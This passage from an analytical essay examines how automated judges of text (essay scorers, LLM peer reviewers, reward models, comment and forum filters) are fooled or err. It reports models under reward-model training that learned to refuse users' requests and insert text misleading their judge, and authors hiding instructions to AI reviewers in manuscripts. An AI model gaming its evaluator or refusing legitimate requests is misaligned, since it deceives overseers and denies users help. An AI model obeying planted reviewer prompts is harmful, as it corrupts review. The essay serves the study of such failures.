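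The usual way to measure a model's preference is to check whether it gives the correct answer a higher probability than one incorrect answer. This can mislead. Suppose half the solutions to a problem are correct and the other half are spread evenly over ten different mistakes. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer 50% and each mistake 5%, so the correct answer wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the mistakes the data could have contained:

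share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible mistake)).

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50%. The table shows the share for two model sizes on problems they hadn't seen.

| Incorrect solutions in training | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| One false rule, applied consistently | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| A mistake that depends on one digit in the problem | 43.4% | 43.7% |
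| None | 97.2% | 99.0% |

The models modestly preferred the correct answer to random mistakes, but showed no preference between the correct answer and one produced by a consistent false rule. When the mistake varied but could be predicted from a digit in the problem, they preferred the correct answer less than 50% of the time. They still preferred it when it was compared only with the particular mistake they had seen in training, so the result doesn't mean that they favoured that mistake. They may just have been less sure of the arithmetic.

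Frequency mattered a great deal when the errors were consistent. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, a model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of comparisons. This rose to 90% of comparisons when 80% of the solutions followed the false rule. Random mistakes were easier to overcome. With four incorrect solutions of this kind for every correct one, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 36.1%, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would predict.

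Krestnikov found the same weakness in ordinary prose by replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of the original and altered text had no preference for the original.

These results come from one author's preprint, which tested models far smaller than commercial ones. Krestnikov withdrew three claims from an earlier version after finding that the usual measure had exaggerated the preference for correct answers. In one unexplained exception, the models did favour the correct answer when the false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct.

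Still, the main pattern makes it less likely that training alone will filter out misinformation. Typing errors and misremembered dates are fairly random, but a conspiracy theory or a school of quack medicine can be consistent across thousands of pages. If the texts also differ in style, style may influence the model more than truth does. Krestnikov cites *Formality is favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that models trained on conflicting claims tend to follow the more formal text. A model with that tendency would learn more from Coherence, the polished nonsense, than from Zircon, the clumsy but sound argument.

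### Probes for truth

If a model represents truth internally, developers could try to read that representation directly. They would run true and false statements through the model and record its activations, a list of numbers h, for each one. They would then train a linear probe, which fits weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The weights define a "truth direction" in the space of activations. Marks and Tegmark (2024) and Bürger et al. (2024) reported such directions.

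A probe's accuracy on one kind of sentence is weak evidence of its accuracy on another, so negation is a good test of what the probe detects. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements separated true from false almost perfectly from the model's fourth layer onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes got negated statements almost exactly backwards. They would rate "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Japan" as false. These layers may register whether "Paris" and "France" belong together without yet taking the "not" into account. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues had already found the same failure on negated statements.

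*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) nonetheless reports that probes generalise well to logical transformations of statements and to question answering. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation improved the transfer considerably. Web pages are more like the longer conversations, since a false claim can appear anywhere in them.

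Even a perfect truth probe would not be a judge of reasoning. Like a fact-checker, it would prefer Mountains, with its true conclusion, to Cooling. Nor would it help to check every sentence separately. Compare these two arguments:

> Uranium turns into lead at a known rate. Zircon crystals take in uranium when they form, but hardly any lead. So the lead in a zircon crystal shows how old the crystal is.

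> Uranium turns into lead at a known rate. Zircon crystals are popular as gemstones. So the lead in a zircon crystal shows how old it is.

Every sentence in both arguments is true or nearly true, so a truth probe would score them alike. But only the first explains why the lead must have come from uranium. Truth is a property of individual statements, so it doesn't capture cogency, which depends on how statements bear on one another.

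Researchers could train a probe on pairs like this one, in which all the statements are true but only one argument supports its conclusion, and then test it on new subjects. Success would be better evidence of a general sense of reasoning quality than any truth direction. The experiment would also need pairs like Cooling and Mountains, so that the probe couldn't succeed by checking whether the conclusion is true.

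## When writers try to raise the score

Most of the texts in the studies so far came from people who weren't writing for the judge. Once a filter is in regular use, some people will write for its score. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares the problem to judging people by their bookshelves. A house full of books probably belongs to someone well read, but anyone can buy books by the foot, so the shelves are a good sign only while few people buy books to impress visitors.

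### A filter that rewards citations

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 pages, half of them sound, and keeps any page that cites a source. At first, 80% of the sound pages and 20% of the unsound ones cite a source. The table shows what happens when writers learn the rule and add citations that don't support anything.

| Who adds citations | Sound pages kept | Unsound pages kept | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
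| Nobody | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Half of those without any | 450 | 300 | 60% |
| Everyone without any | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Only writers of unsound pages | 400 | 500 | 44% |

The filter's rule and the quality of each page are the same in every row. In the third row, the filter keeps every page, so it has no effect. In the last row, it does worse than no filter. That case is plausible because spammers study filters, while careful amateurs may not know they exist.

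Trying to raise the score does no harm if it leads writers to improve their pages. If 200 writers of unsound pages had made them sound by finding sources that supported their claims, the filter would have kept 600 sound pages and 100 unsound ones, so about 86% of the kept pages would have been sound. But a language model can add decorative citations in seconds, or apply the Wikipedia-style rewriting that raised educational scores, while finding real evidence still takes work.

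### Nonsense essays

Automated essay scoring has the longest record of this problem. Ellis Page, who pioneered it in the 1960s, distinguished the quality he wanted to measure from the countable features he used as stand-ins, such as the share of uncommon words. E-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), likewise measured features such as vocabulary, grammatical errors, and the number and length of an essay's parts, then combined them in a formula fitted to human grades.

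In 2014 Perelman and three students built the BABEL Generator, which turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. One essay contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted the essays to a practice site for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, where e-rater graded them from 1 to 6. All 38 essays in his results scored at least 4, and 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words. *BABEL Generator*, Perelman's web page about the experiment, also records another essay that got a 0 for being off topic, with a notice that it was too long to score accurately.

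ETS researchers replied with a larger test of 106,239 BABEL essays, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version, which had new measures of coherence and grammar, gave lower scores on three of the five writing tasks, but the scores were still much too high.

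Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell BABEL essays from real ones, and it made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. It flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real exams, according to the paper's breakdown by task. (The abstract gives 76, the figure for one task.) Human graders had scored all but one of those 90 at 0 or 1 or marked them unscorable, so the classifier did almost no harm to honest students. ETS normally sends flagged essays from important exams to a human grader.

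Perelman objects that this solves the wrong problem. Students can't run BABEL in an exam, but they can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and he expects the classifier to miss that. The classifier's perfect accuracy doesn't refute him, because BABEL's vocabulary scores didn't overlap at all with those of real essays, so the classifier could recognise the generator's style without detecting nonsense. Cahill and colleagues write that essays with only some nonsense would be harder to identify.

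It is less clear how much real students can gain. In an earlier ETS experiment, replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80% to 90% of e-rater's scores unchanged. But ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human graders did. They suggested that one reason might be coaching schools, where students memorise long passages.

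Neural essay scorers have the problem too. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) reports that two of them gave a BABEL essay 22 and 18 points out of 30. One counted some rare words against the essay, so its weakness differed from e-rater's.

With current language models, fluent, competent text is a bigger concern than gibberish. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for an Estonian school-leaving exam. A grader built on a GPT model gave 19 of them the maximum of 27 points and the other one 26 points. It gave students' essays an average of 18.2, while human graders gave them 13.95. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the generated essays were very good or the grader favours the way such models write.

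### Hidden instructions and fabricated papers

An LLM judge reads instructions and documents in the same form, so it can mistake text in a document for an instruction. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding messages to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 such manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. Their instructions ranged from simple requests for a positive review to detailed evaluation frameworks. The paper rejects the defence that the messages were traps for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI, because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A search in July 2025 found no hidden messages in published, peer-reviewed papers, but authors could have deleted them before publication.

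*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that current models are still susceptible to planted instructions. The effect varies considerably between systems. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several reviewing systems on 50 rejected papers with planted text. Even for the system whose average score changed least, the changes varied widely between papers, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. A small classifier like fastText is immune to this attack because it doesn't follow instructions, but it is easier to fool with vocabulary.

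Fabricated papers can succeed without addressing the reviewer. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers that reported experiments nobody had run. Three models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers, and the researchers averaged their scores. They set two acceptance thresholds using 200 real submissions to the conference ICLR 2025. The stricter one was meant to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. Real papers that met the looser one had an estimated 50% chance of acceptance by human reviewers.

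Depending on the type of fabrication, the panel accepted between 32% and 67% of the papers at the stricter threshold, and between 49% and 82% at the looser one. At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern in 31% to 52% of cases, but this often made little difference to the score. o4-mini gave acceptance-level scores to half of the papers it had flagged itself for one type of fabrication, and to all of them for three other types.

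The researchers then told the reviewers to check explicitly for fabrication in a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers with at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. The models classified between 45% and 67% of the papers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model caught 82% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 45% of the real ones. If 5% of submissions were fabricated, about 91% of the papers it flagged would be real.

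These reviewers are no longer the strongest models, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether human reviewers would have done better. But GPT-5 knew nothing about the reviewers and got no feedback, so a persistent fraudster might well have had more success. Even a perfect judge of reasoning wouldn't solve the whole problem. If an author invents data that fully support the conclusion, the text can still have high epistemic quality, and exposing the lie requires evidence from outside the text.

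Less dishonest methods can also raise scores. In *Review Arcade* (2026), automated rewriting with superficial edits raised the overall LLM review score of 36% of papers. Allowing the system to fabricate evidence significantly raised scores for rejected papers but not across the full dataset. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), LLM reviewers accepted 78% of papers written by language models and 49% of those written by people. Neither result shows how human reviewers would have judged the same texts.

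### Models trained to please a judge

Developers often train a language model by having a judge score its answers and adjusting the model to raise its scores. The model can make hundreds of thousands of attempts, so this training is a severe test of the judge, and researchers can measure it closely.

The founding study, from the GPT-3 era, is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" judge in place of human opinion and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then searched for answers that the smaller judges scored highly and checked how the gold judge scored them.

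One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, much as a publisher might draft a page n times and post the version that a filter likes best. They measured the strength of this selection by

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n),

which is 0 for a single draft, about 2.4 for 1,000 drafts and about 3.2 for 60,000. The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed the formula

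R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the small judge. It rises until d = α/(2β), then falls, and is back where it started at d = α/β. The small judge's own score kept rising. Larger judges allowed a higher peak, but training with reinforcement learning instead of repeated drafts produced the same rise and fall.

Random errors alone can't easily explain the fall. Suppose a judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Each extra point of score then predicts an increase in true quality of

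Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

or half a point if the variances are equal. High-scoring texts would be worse than their scores suggested, but still better on average than low-scoring ones. A fall in true quality suggests that the search has found a kind of text the judge consistently overrates.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that training depends on the judge's accuracy on the best answers, which its average accuracy can hide. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report results that support this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned judges with up to 14 billion parameters to imitate gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, and used them to train three other models. With judges that scored answers directly, most of the trained models eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from them while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell, and using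 larger judges only delayed this.

A test on ordinary answers would not have predicted how training with each judge turned out. A 14-billion-parameter judge, which also had a written rubric for each question, reached an agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.897 with gpt-oss-120b. An 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring reached 0.893. Training with the first judge lowered the scores gpt-oss-120b gave, while training with the second raised them.

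When the researchers read about 100 answers from one model whose scores had risen after training with a reasoning judge, they found that it was refusing users' requests and adding text that misled the judge. The same approach misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. GPT-4.1 rated the model's answers above Gemini 2.0 Flash's in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. Researchers relying on either large judge would have concluded that the model had improved greatly.

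In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested judges that mark answers against a list of criteria. They trained a small model on medical and science questions and had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the marks. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the scores it gave rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. Among the criteria for which the model newly earned credit at each stage, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, that share stayed between 15% and 28%.

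Even the stronger judge couldn't make up for gaps in the criteria. Judges using the medical criteria preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions, but without the criteria, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A rubric for reasoning could easily have the same imbalance, because "mentions a counterargument" is easier to write down than all the ways an argument can mislead.

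The panel's scores aren't ground truth, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each main condition. But as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a fixed bias in one judge can't make its scores rise while another's fall. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous scores, though it doesn't rule out biases shared by its judges. Both can be right if most of the errors are random, since random errors tend to cancel out over many examples. If an error always favours the same feature, the model can learn to produce that feature.

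### Defences and their costs

Keeping the criteria secret makes them harder to target, but common shortcuts don't require inside knowledge. Perelman's group based BABEL largely on published descriptions of e-rater, and it also got high scores from three other programs. GPT-5 fooled Jiang's reviewers without any information about them. Changing the criteria may help for a while, but Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to counter the misleading answers, and the judge still failed to detect them. Secrecy also prevents honest writers from learning why a filter rejected their work, and outsiders from checking the filter for bias. Frequent changes make old and new scores hard to compare.

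Using several judges works only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each independently accept 20% of bad texts, a majority will accept about 10% and all three will accept 0.8%. If they share a weakness, all three may still accept 20%. Jiang and colleagues prove that averaging more reviewers reduces random variation, but their panel of three accepted most of the papers with the most successful type of fabrication. A panel also multiplies the cost. At the forecasting study's price, three judges would cost about $21 million for a billion short texts. Requiring all three to accept a text would also discard 27% of good texts if each judge independently rejected 10% of them.

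Checking claims against their sources addresses the problem more directly. In the citation example, suppose everyone has added citations, and a checker catches 60% of the unsound pages but wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. The filter would keep 450 sound pages and 200 unsound ones, raising the sound share from 50% to 69%. The 60% may be optimistic, because it is about the best rate at which models caught the hardest errors in the legal-citation study. The checker also has to find and read every source, and some are behind paywalls. Checking won't catch invented data unless the author has to supply the records behind them. A strict version would also reject Zircon, the clumsy but sound text, because it cites nothing.

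An author's track record is harder to fake than a single text, and in the forecasting study average scores predicted accuracy better than single scores. But newcomers have no record, and a site with a good one can sell its name. Reputation can also outweigh the quality of the text, as the masthead experiments showed. *Prestige over merit* (2025) audits LLMs for this bias in peer review.

Human audits of random samples have worked well in these studies. People reading about 100 answers found what two large judge models had missed, and human graders had already given very low marks to nearly all the exam essays that ETS's classifier flagged. If 5% of accepted texts use a trick that a reader would recognise, a random sample of 100 will include at least one 99.4% of the time. If only 1% do, the chance falls to 63%. Developers can use an audit to decide when to stop trusting the score, but it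 doesn't remove bad texts outside the sample.

Reading 1,000 texts at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours. Jiang and colleagues recommend accepting a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag. With their fabrication check on, up to 86% of the papers would have needed a human decision.

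## Filters in use and the texts they wrongly reject

Several organisations already screen more writing than their staff could read closely. They mostly look for features that are easier to check than reasoning, such as fabricated references or signs that a language model wrote the text.

### arXiv's submission rules

arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, almost twice as many as in September 2024. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, attributes part of the increase to AI tools and reports that the month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

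Volunteer experts moderate the submissions. They can decline a paper for careless preparation, lack of originality or misrepresented data, but they don't peer-review it or give the author feedback. Authors can appeal, although section chairs seldom overrule a moderator's judgement of a paper's content.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each author to two new papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. The limit doesn't depend on the text, so it can't favour one writing style over another, but it delays an author's third paper in a month even if the paper is good. The news site The Decoder reports that, in computer science, arXiv now takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. This leaves the judgement to other people, who may take months.

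arXiv can also suspend authors for a year if they submit a language model's output without checking it. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this requires "incontrovertible evidence". Examples include citations to papers that don't exist and a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. According to ETV Bharat (2026), a moderator flags the paper, a section chair must independently confirm the evidence, and the author can appeal. After the suspension, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them.

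Such a strict standard should produce few false positives, because authors who check their references rarely leave in an invented one. It probably misses a lot, since anyone can delete a stray chatbot comment and still submit a bad argument. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the rule but warned that arXiv may be unable to enforce it at scale.

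### Perspective's scores for comments

Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates online comments from their text alone, comes closer to scoring reasoning. It has experimental scores for seven qualities, including reasoning and nuance, that might help people with different views talk to each other. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* have used Perspective to filter or rank comments for civility.

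Perspective will produce these scores only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and fewer people need a separate tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for researchers who have used Perspective as a measurement tool. Once the service closes, outsiders will no longer be able to rerun the scores or test them for bias.

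Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity*, describe how Jigsaw built a related score for constructiveness, defined as making specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect or provocation. Three to ten crowd workers tagged each training comment, and its label was the fraction who called it constructive. On new comments, the score had an AUC of 0.857, meaning it would rank a constructive comment above an unconstructive one about 86% of the time. A score for personal stories reached 0.957, presumably because a story is easier to recognise than a well-reasoned point. The researchers also tried a nuance score but left it out of the study because others performed better.

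Constructiveness combines reasoning with politeness, so a rude but rigorous comment could get a low score. The label also doesn't require evidence. One of Jigsaw's examples of a constructive comment asserts, without support, that climate science is as sound as the physics of gravity and that talk of doomsday won't persuade rural people.

Saltz and colleagues used the score to rank comments instead of removing them. They showed 460 American news readers ten comments on a political opinion piece and ten on a restaurant guide. For the political piece, the average trustworthiness rating was 2.35 on a four-point scale with the most constructive comments, compared with 1.89 with the comments that the newspaper's site displayed first. For the restaurant guide, ranking by constructiveness did not significantly change trust. These ratings are readers' impressions, which may not match the comments'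 accuracy. The most constructive comments were typically longer, and some readers found them exhausting.

### AI reviews at a conference

AAAI-26, a large AI conference, had a language-model system write one review for each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and contained no scores or recommendations. Each appeared beside at least two human reviews, and people made all the decisions. Authors whose papers reached the second round could reply to the AI review, while the others saw it only with their rejection.

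Biswas and colleagues tested the system by planting one fault in each of 783 copies of published papers. The system found 64% of the faults, while a single prompt found 43%. The system did best on technical correctness (76%) and worst on the significance of the work (45%). These figures do not show how often it would object to something sound.

The researchers also received 5,834 responses to a survey of authors, reviewers and chairs. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. But they thought AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasise minor problems. In written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond, so these averages may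 not represent everyone at the conference.

Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. A mistaken AI review was therefore unlikely to get a paper rejected by itself, though even a small share could affect many papers at a conference this large.

### Screening posts on forums

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, screens posts for AI authorship. Its *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from using any AI text. A later announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, extends automatic rejection to established users. The site rejects any post that scores above a threshold on its detector, and the moderators said they would lower the threshold. Authors can still include AI text in a labelled block.

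The detector measures whether a language model wrote the text, not how well the text argues. In the comments on *New LessWrong Editor!*, a defender of the policy explained that it exists to keep posts as testimony, so that if a post includes "I was surprised by this", a person actually was surprised. One writer objected that several of his widely read posts had relied heavily on a language model. The reply was that the detector would not have flagged any of the four he linked to, so it evidently lets some heavily assisted writing through.

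Another user dictated drafts for Claude to tidy up and at first thought the results were no worse than his normal writing. He later decided they were useless and replaced almost every sentence. He mostly blamed his dictation, but his experience supports the moderators' view that authors are bad at judging such text themselves.

LessWrong publishes a list of the posts it rejects, so outsiders can look for mistakes. Its team has also offered to check heavily edited posts before publication. Other forums use milder measures. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a moderator describes an agent built on GPT-5.5 that flags new members' topics when it finds signs of AI writing and sends a polite explanation.

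### The same filter on two collections

As we saw with research papers, a filter that works well on a collection with many bad texts can do harm on one with few. Suppose a filter flags 90% of bad texts and 10% of good ones, and we run it on 1,000 texts from each of two collections.

| Collection | Bad texts | Bad texts flagged | Good texts flagged | Share of flagged texts that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
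| Web crawl | 800 | 720 | 20 | 97% |
| Selected forum | 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |

On the web crawl, discarding the 740 flagged texts raises the share of good texts from 20% to 69% and loses one good text for every 36 bad ones removed. On the forum, discarding the 140 flagged texts raises the share only from 95% to 99.4% and loses about two good texts for every bad one removed.

The filter flags 90% of bad texts and 10% of good ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a text is bad by 9. On the web crawl, the odds rise from 4:1 to 36:1. On the forum, they rise from 1:19 to 9:19, so a flagged post is still more likely to be good than bad. With this filter, most flags are mistakes whenever fewer than one text in ten is bad. For 90% of the flagged forum posts to be bad, the filter could flag only about 0.5% of good posts.

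In practice, the forum's results would probably be even worse than the figures in the table. Its members have already learned to write in the expected style, so good and bad posts look more alike than good and bad web pages do. Mistakes also do more harm there, because a newcomer whose careful first post disappears may not write another, whereas a developer who loses a good web page can usually find a similar one.

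### Whose writing gets rejected

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose writers who use a minority dialect produce a fifth of the forum's 950 good posts. If the filter flags 30% of their good posts and 5% of everyone else's, it flags 10% of good posts overall, but those writers receive 57 of the 95 mistaken flags.

Researchers have measured this kind of bias in civility filters. Revel and colleagues cite two studies: Sap and colleagues (2019) found that these filters disproportionately flag comments in African American English, and Lee and colleagues (2024) found the same for comments about encounters with racism. A filter for reasoning might not share these biases, but it could easily become biased against African American English if the people who labelled its training data took standard English as a sign of careful thought. GPT-3's quality filter, as we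 saw, gave lower scores to school newspapers from poorer and more rural areas.

Second-language writers face a similar risk when developers deliberately reward polished English, as the general-purpose Gemini prompt described earlier does. Detectors of AI writing may also flag their work, because people who are unsure of their English may ask a language model to correct it. *A Constructive Newcomer’s Reflection on LessWrong’s AI-Writing Policy* raises this plausible but unmeasured danger of false positives and recommends judging posts by their content.

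The evidence of political bias comes from the comparison with NewsGuard's ratings, in which language models rated reliable right-leaning outlets most harshly. But the models judged outlets from their home pages, and they might treat a single well-argued essay differently. A better test would use arguments for opposing policies that raters from both sides considered equally cogent.

Some filters favour machine-written text and others penalise it. The LLM reviewers in *LLM-REVal* favoured papers by language models over papers by people. If a conference has a fixed number of places, this preference pushes out human authors, although some of the machine-written papers may have been better. LessWrong's detector, by contrast, can reject a sound argument because a language model phrased it.

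It is harder to say whether filters reject unorthodox but sound ideas. The AAAI-26 system is weak at judging novelty, so it might misjudge unusual papers, but this doesn't mean it would consistently rate them too low. Still, there is reason to expect some bias against them. A judge that marks down premises for conflicting with current knowledge will usually be right, but it will also mark down the occasional paper that shows current knowledge to be wrong.

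### The case for filtering anyway

People who run these filters can reply that the alternatives are worse. AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to handle them. Saltz and colleagues point out that many news sites have closed their comment sections rather than moderate them, which removes thoughtful comments along with abusive ones.

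Human screening also makes mistakes, as the NeurIPS committees and the raters of forecasters' explanations showed. Lee and colleagues found that both humans and machines silence people who share encounters with racism online, so replacing the machine with a person wouldn't necessarily protect those writers. In the LessWrong discussion, one member of the team said his own test for AI slop was "I know it when I see it". Such a judgement is hard to audit, whereas developers can run a classifier on thousands of pairs of texts that differ only in dialect and compare the scores.

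This is a good argument for comparing filters with real moderators instead of ideal ones, but a weaker one for using the same filter everywhere. A writer whose style one moderator dislikes can try another site, where the moderator may disagree. That doesn't help if every site uses the same model, because it will make the same mistakes about the writer's work on each one.

### Rejecting, flagging and ranking

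Many of the mistakes in the forum example come from using the filter without human review. Suppose human moderators are only as accurate as the filter, also rejecting 90% of bad posts and 10% of good ones. The table shows the average results for the same 1,000 posts, of which 50 are bad.

| Procedure | Posts that people read | Bad posts removed | Good posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter rejects posts | 0 | 45 | 95 |
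| People read every post | 1,000 | 45 | 95 |
| People read only flagged posts | 140 | 40.5 | 9.5 |

Having people read the flagged posts removes almost as many bad posts as the other two procedures, but only a tenth as many good ones. It also takes 14% of the time needed to read everything. For arXiv's suspensions, a section chair must likewise confirm what a moderator has flagged. Jigsaw also describes a moderation tool used by the *New York Times* in which the scores assist human reviewers.

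As with a panel of LLM judges, having moderators check flagged posts works only if they and the filter make different mistakes. If moderators trust the flag, they will remove all 95 good posts anyway, and if they and the filter both wrongly reject posts in the same dialect, the second check will do little to help people who write in it. Moderators could reduce the first problem by reading flagged posts mixed with unflagged ones, without seeing the scores, though this would take more time. In a web crawl of a billion pages, nobody could read more than a tiny sample of the flagged texts, so developers have to accept automatic rejection or find a filter that makes fewer mistakes.

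Ranking does not reject comments outright, but a comment at the bottom of a long list may have no readers. Revel and colleagues tested how ranking affects the range of views people see. For each of ten questions about campus protests, they selected eight comments and measured the share of participants who approved of none of them. That share averaged 18% when they selected the comments with the most approval, but only 4% when they selected by the average of Perspective's seven experimental scores.

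The researchers then added a rule to protect minority views. With about 300 participants and eight comments to select, the rule requires that whenever at least 38 people all approve of the same comment, at least one of them approves of a selected comment. This reduced the share left out to 5% when ranking by approval and 2% when ranking by Perspective's scores. When ranking by approval, the rule lowered the total approval score by only about 5%.

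This is encouraging evidence that a score for the quality of a conversation doesn't have to narrow the range of opinions. But the participants voted on only a small share of the comments, and a model predicted the rest of their votes. Revel and colleagues warn that the model may have predicted more approval for longer comments, which also tend to get higher Perspective scores. An average of seven scores is also a poor measure of reasoning alone.

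Appeals give a poor estimate of how often these systems wrongly reject texts, because many of the people affected never appeal. Reading a random sample of the rejected texts gives a better one. If the forum's moderators read 100 of the 140 flagged posts, chosen at random, they would find about 68 good ones and know that the filter shouldn't be used to reject posts automatically.
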